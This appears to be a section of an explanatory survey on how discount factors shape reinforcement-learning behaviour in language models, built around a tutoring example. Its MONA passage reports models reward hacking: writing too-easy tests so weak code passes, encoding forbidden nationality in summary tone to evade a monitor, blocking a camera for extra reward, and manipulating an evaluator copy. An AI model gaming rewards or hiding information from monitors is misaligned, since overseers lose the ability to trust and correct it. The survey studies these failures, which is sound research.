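Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with one change. After reaching the goal, the agent went back to the start and kept earning reward, so the goal no longer cut off future praise. In the example above, the robot could then repeat its six-step route forever. With γ = 0.99, that would be worth 246, compared with 50 for circling.

In an endless task, a trainer who is generous with every reward also does no harm, at least if the agent finds the best policy. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1−γ), so the policies' ranking doesn't change. In a task that ends, the same constant favors policies that take longer to finish.

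With 107 trainers, agents in the continuing version succeeded at similar rates for every γ below 1. Agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of reaching the goal five times, but the differences from lower values were not significant.

The far-sighted agents also seem to have learned more than a single route to the goal. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably by starting them from each of ten squares that were not on the best path. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another, compared with one of 14 for γ = 0.9 and none for lower values. Agents with different discount factors may have explored different squares during training, which could explain part of the difference in the first test.

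One reason to keep a long horizon when possible is that a myopic agent needs its trainer to reward every correct move, so it has trouble when the correct move changes. Similarly, a tutor that has only learned which replies teachers like may not know what to do when a familiar explanation fails.

Using a continuing task didn't solve the problem for a more practical algorithm. The successful agents updated their estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large environment. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that concentrated its updates on squares near the agent. The median number of moves before first reaching the goal rose from 70 to 250. All estimates started at 0 and most rewards were positive, so the agent rated familiar squares above unexplored ones and tended to stay near them.

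Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications and, for research, far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. Their advice dates from 2014 and rests on two small tasks. A tutoring model that started another problem after each solution would no longer have a reason to delay finishing, but each reward would still have to reflect what the student learned.

### Plans that exploit the reward

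A long horizon can also teach a model to set up a high reward that it hasn't earned. Suppose a tutor writes a quiz and then teaches the student who will take it. A teacher rates a thorough quiz 0.8 and an easy one 0.7, because the questions in both are correct. The student then scores 0.5 on the thorough quiz or 1.0 on the easy one. If the tutor's return for writing the quiz is the teacher's rating plus γ times the student's score, the easy quiz has the higher return at every γ above 0.2. With γ = 1, the returns are 1.7 for the easy quiz and 1.3 for the thorough one. With γ = 0, only the teacher's rating counts, so the thorough quiz has the higher return.

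Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*: a model gets a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later rewards count, as with γ = 0. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, supplies the judgement about the future.

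The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, or the model could again gain by arranging a favourable outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings:

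- *Programming.* A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests.
- *Loan applications.* A language model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The data was constructed so that using nationality would improve the decisions.
- *A grid with a camera.* An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. If it blocked the camera that watched the hole, it could push in two and get extra reward.

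Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA gave earlier steps no credit for later rewards. The comparison therefore comes much closer to isolating the effect of the horizon than the tutoring experiments described earlier.

In the programming task, models given ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. Models trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The set-up is somewhat unnatural, because Farquhar and colleagues had to instruct the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start, since it was already too good at such problems.

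In the loan task, the model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, but changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the model's score. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

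The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

### Who supplies the foresight?

The drawback of MONA is that a model learns only those long-range strategies that its overseer can recognise as useful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A model trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. Similarly, a tutor trained with MONA could learn to give hints if teachers expected hints to help, but it probably wouldn't discover an effective way of teaching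 that looked wrong to them.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for more capable systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of myopic training because a model may learn to pursue goals within a task anyway. MONA removes one incentive for long-range plans but can't guarantee that a model has no such plans.

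MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward in a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A tutor could likewise give the answer because the student will like it, and setting γ to 0 would only make the student's immediate rating more important.

RLHS deals with that problem by showing evaluators a simulated outcome, which is close to what MONA forbids. Farquhar and colleagues tested the danger of using outcomes in the loan task by basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Showing evaluators the outcome can correct false expectations, but it can also reward a model for manipulating the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prefer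 to keep evaluators' judgements independent of outcomes and help them get better at spotting bad individual actions.

A developer can also choose a horizon between the two extremes. One version of MONA counts the rewards of the next few steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and the amount of noise in the approval. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed one box into the hole, as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons in between gave good results.

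A tutor's designer would face the same choice with much less information. The experimenters could calculate perfect approval for a small grid and then add noise, but a teacher who reads a single hint can only estimate what the student will remember next week. If those estimates are poor, the tutor has to learn from later test results to teach well, and it must not be able to make the test easier.

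## Can behaviour show how much a model values the future?

A single choice can't show how much a model values the future, because a larger later reward and a higher discount factor can lead to the same action. Suppose two tutors both give a hint when a student asks for the answer, although the answer would earn a reward of 1 now and the hint is rewarded ten turns later. One tutor may give the hint because its later reward is larger, and the other because its discount factor is higher.

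| | γ | Later reward | Value of the hint today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 0.95 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Tutor B | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |

An observer who assumed the later reward was 2 would conclude from the hint that γ is above 0.933, which is wrong for tutor B. The earlier tutor, which was trained on teachers' ratings and has γ = 0, would also give the hint.

If we know the rewards, a model's behaviour narrows γ only to a range. In the endless tutoring example, a tutor that teaches every new student could have any γ above 0.894.

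### Narrowing down the discount factor

In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi calculate which values of γ are consistent with an observed policy. In their simplest example, an agent can take 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. Waiting is worth γ/(1−γ), which is more than 1 when γ is above 1/2. An agent that waits could therefore have a γ of 0.51 or 0.99.

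Their algorithm uses Smallwood's 1966 result that whenever raising γ changes the optimal policy of a finite problem, the action changes in only one state. It finds the ends of the range by comparing the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in one state and solving for the γ at which the two policies have the same value.

The range can become very wide if the agent is only nearly optimal. In an example with four states, one policy is optimal only when γ is above 0.91, but it earns at least 90% of the best possible value, averaged over the starting states, for every γ from about 0.09 upwards. If the agent might be making small mistakes, we can infer very little about its γ from its policy.

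Observing the agent in several environments reveals more about its discount factor, γ. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with γ = 0.9 and changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages. They kept only the values of γ consistent with the policy at every stage. These values ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 in a problem with 50 states, and both ends of the range rounded to 0.90 in a problem with 100 states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) similarly discusses how combining behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity about unknown rewards.

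The calculation requires the observer to know every reward, every transition probability and the agent's whole policy. Nobody has this information for a language model that tutors real students. A simpler test would change only the size and the delay of the later reward. Suppose a tutor is indifferent between giving the answer, for an unknown reward r, and waiting k₁ turns for a reward of R₁. It is also indifferent between r and waiting k₂ turns for R₂. Then

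γ^k₁ R₁ = r = γ^k₂ R₂

and the unknown r drops out:

γ = (R₁/R₂)^(1/(k₂−k₁))

If the tutor is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and 1.69 after five turns, and between 1 now and 2.87 after ten, its discount factor γ is about 0.90 per turn. A third delay would test whether γ is constant. If it is, the tutor should be indifferent between 1 now and about 4.86 after fifteen turns.

This works only if the amounts measure what the tutor values. If the value of a reward grows with the square root of its size, the same choices imply a γ of 0.95. Fievet's point that a person's choices can fit several discount rates therefore also applies to models.

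### Moving foresight into the reward

When the rewards are unknown, even a complete policy can't reveal γ. This follows from a result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

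F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless interaction with bounded potentials, the discounted sum of the additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The additions change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. An interaction that ends gives the same result if its final state has a potential of 0.

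*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the learner choose a worse policy in some problems. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. If the reward had been based on a potential, with γ = 1, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding back earned.

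The potential can also be the optimal value function, V\*. The expected reward for an action, including the addition, is then

E[r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s)

The first term is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. For the best action it equals V\*(s), so the result is 0, and for any worse action the result is negative. A learner with γ = 0 therefore picks the best action in every state.

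The endless tutoring example shows this with γ = 0.9 in the formula:

| Lessons completed | V\* | New reward for answering | New reward for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.103 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.67 | −0.067 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.3 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.2 | 0 |

A myopic tutor trained on the new rewards teaches every student, as does a tutor trained with γ = 0.9 on the original rewards, so their choices in this problem can't be used to tell them apart. The designer has moved the foresight from the training algorithm into the reward, much as MONA does with an overseer's approval.

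Usually a designer can only estimate V\*, and a myopic learner depends heavily on that estimate. If the estimate for a student with one completed lesson were 8.65 instead of 8.67, the new reward for teaching a beginner would fall to −0.018, and the myopic tutor would give the answer. Teaching would still be the best policy for a learner that keeps γ = 0.9, because the choice of potential doesn't change which policy is best for that learner.

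A learner's starting point can have the same effect as added rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that has the potential built into its initial value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. This proof doesn't cover language models, but they too have already learned a lot, from human text, before reinforcement learning begins. The tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained only to imitate GPT-4o already withheld answers, so patient tutoring need not come from a discount factor.

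### Selecting myopic learners by their later results

Far-sighted behaviour can also emerge when the reward is myopic and γ is 0. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had learners play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past choices. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperation is the better policy only when γ is above 0.5, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect.

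Learners trained with a basic algorithm, REINFORCE, nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each still trained with γ = 0. Learners that had cooperated earlier were earning more when they were compared, so more of them survived.

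A second experiment replaced this selection with an outer training loop that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared again, but not when the loop counted only one step. Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation and high reward tend to occur together.

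The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. Its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting mostly from steps that followed defection, so the estimate for defecting wasn't clearly higher.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. The method worked less well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

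A developer might create similar pressure by training several tutors on immediate ratings and keeping the one with the highest ratings each month. If students who learned more in the first month give higher ratings in the second, this selection favours teaching, even though no tutor is trained on later rewards. However, the 2020 experiments used very small learning systems, and none of the later studies cited here repeats them with a language model.

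### Asking language models about money

Researchers have tried to measure language models' patience by asking them to choose between money now and money later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, a logistic curve fitted to the choices gave the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, money after that delay has a weight of 0.5 relative to money now.

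GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbola, while constant discounting fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. *Utility Engineering* takes this as evidence that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbola can also be steep. With κ = 1 per month, a reward a year away has a weight of only 1/13. The main analysis also left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

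These curves don't look like the flat curve that γ = 1, a common training setting, would produce. If that setting carried over to choices about money, a model would always choose a larger sum over a smaller one, however long the delay. Human discounting is often hyperbolic too, so the models may have learned the pattern from text written by people.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire designed for people, with 27 choices between money today and more money later. It estimates κ per day:

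| | κ | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |

On the questionnaire, the models look far more patient than people, but a second test gave a different result. For each question, the researchers varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's choice changed. Qwen3-4B's choice changed on 26 questions, with an average κ of 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire's estimate. When it had to reason in writing first, its choice changed on only 10. In one case it took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week because the money would be available for immediate needs.

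Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 investment choices each, between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger payment about half the time, and reversing the order of the options changed its choice in at least 94% of cases. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This shows that they can take a deadline into account, but not that they are patient when there is none.

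Sensitivity to the form of the question is an old problem. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-4 was more patient when asked in languages whose grammar marks the future less strongly, while GPT-3.5 chose the sooner payment whatever the amounts. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), several models steered towards sadness did not consistently choose the later payment more often as waiting became more profitable.

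*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much a user should receive for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, with offers from $1 to $25. It used three wordings and, within each, changed only the user's country. Mistral-Large-3's average for each continent was between $9 and $18 under two of the wordings, but under the third it answered $25 for all 193 countries.

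For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which were more consistent, a country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation in the answers, while a measure of its people's patience explained less than 30%. These two models seem to have been estimating what an hour of the user's time is worth, which doesn't require them to be patient.

### From money to tutoring

A choice about money in a prompt has no consequences for the model. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports one model's explanation that it had no use for money and had based its answers on how people commonly decide. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. The same model might therefore appear patient or impatient depending on whose decision its answer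 represents.

Instructions can even specify a discount factor. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives buyer and seller agents one in their prompts and distinguishes it from the actual losses that delay causes the people they represent. Similarly, a tutor model told to prepare students for a June exam might give hints because of that instruction, whatever γ its developer used.

The money questions state both sums and the delay, but a tutor also has to predict whether a hint will help and how much the student will remember. A model that always waits for the larger sum could still give away the answer because it underestimates how much a hint would help. A model that takes the smaller, immediate sum could give the hint because its instructions forbid handing over solutions.

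Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, came closest to connecting choices about money with performance on another task. They compared Qwen3-32B's activations on short-term and long-term answers, then added the difference to the activations while the model was running. Before this change, the model was indifferent between an immediate sum and a later one 2.67 times as large, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Pushing the model towards the short term raised the multiple to 8.34, and pushing it towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

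In travel planning, the same intervention led the model's itineraries to pass a larger share of commonsense checks when it pushed moderately towards the long term, and a smaller share when it pushed towards the short term or very strongly towards the long term. The link to patience is uncertain because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, so the intervention may have changed more than how the model treats time. Unlike withholding an answer, planning a trip also doesn't require giving up an immediate reward.

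### Do models acquire the discount factor used in training?

None of the studies cited here shows that a language model acquires the discount factor γ used in its training as a general preference. The studies of money choices did not compare models trained with different discount factors, and Mráz and Shenk changed a trained model's activations without retraining it. A κ estimated from a model's answers describes those answers and need not correspond to any training setting.

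Changing γ in training changes behaviour on the trained task, as the shorter attempts in AppWorld showed. Ayoub and colleagues also obtained shorter solutions, and the shortening carried over to new mathematics problems. But a model can learn to finish sooner without learning to prefer earlier rewards elsewhere.

To test for a general preference, researchers could train copies of one model with the same rewards and episodes but different discount factors (γ), then give them an unfamiliar tutoring task. The researchers would vary the delay before a test separately from the expected learning gain. If a copy trained with γ = 0.95 per turn had acquired that discount factor, it would wait ten turns only for a reward at least 1.67 times as large as the immediate one. A copy that had acquired γ = 0.99 would wait for a reward 1.11 times as large. Because γ applied only to conversational turns in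 training, repeating the experiment with delays in days would show whether the preference extends to other units of time.
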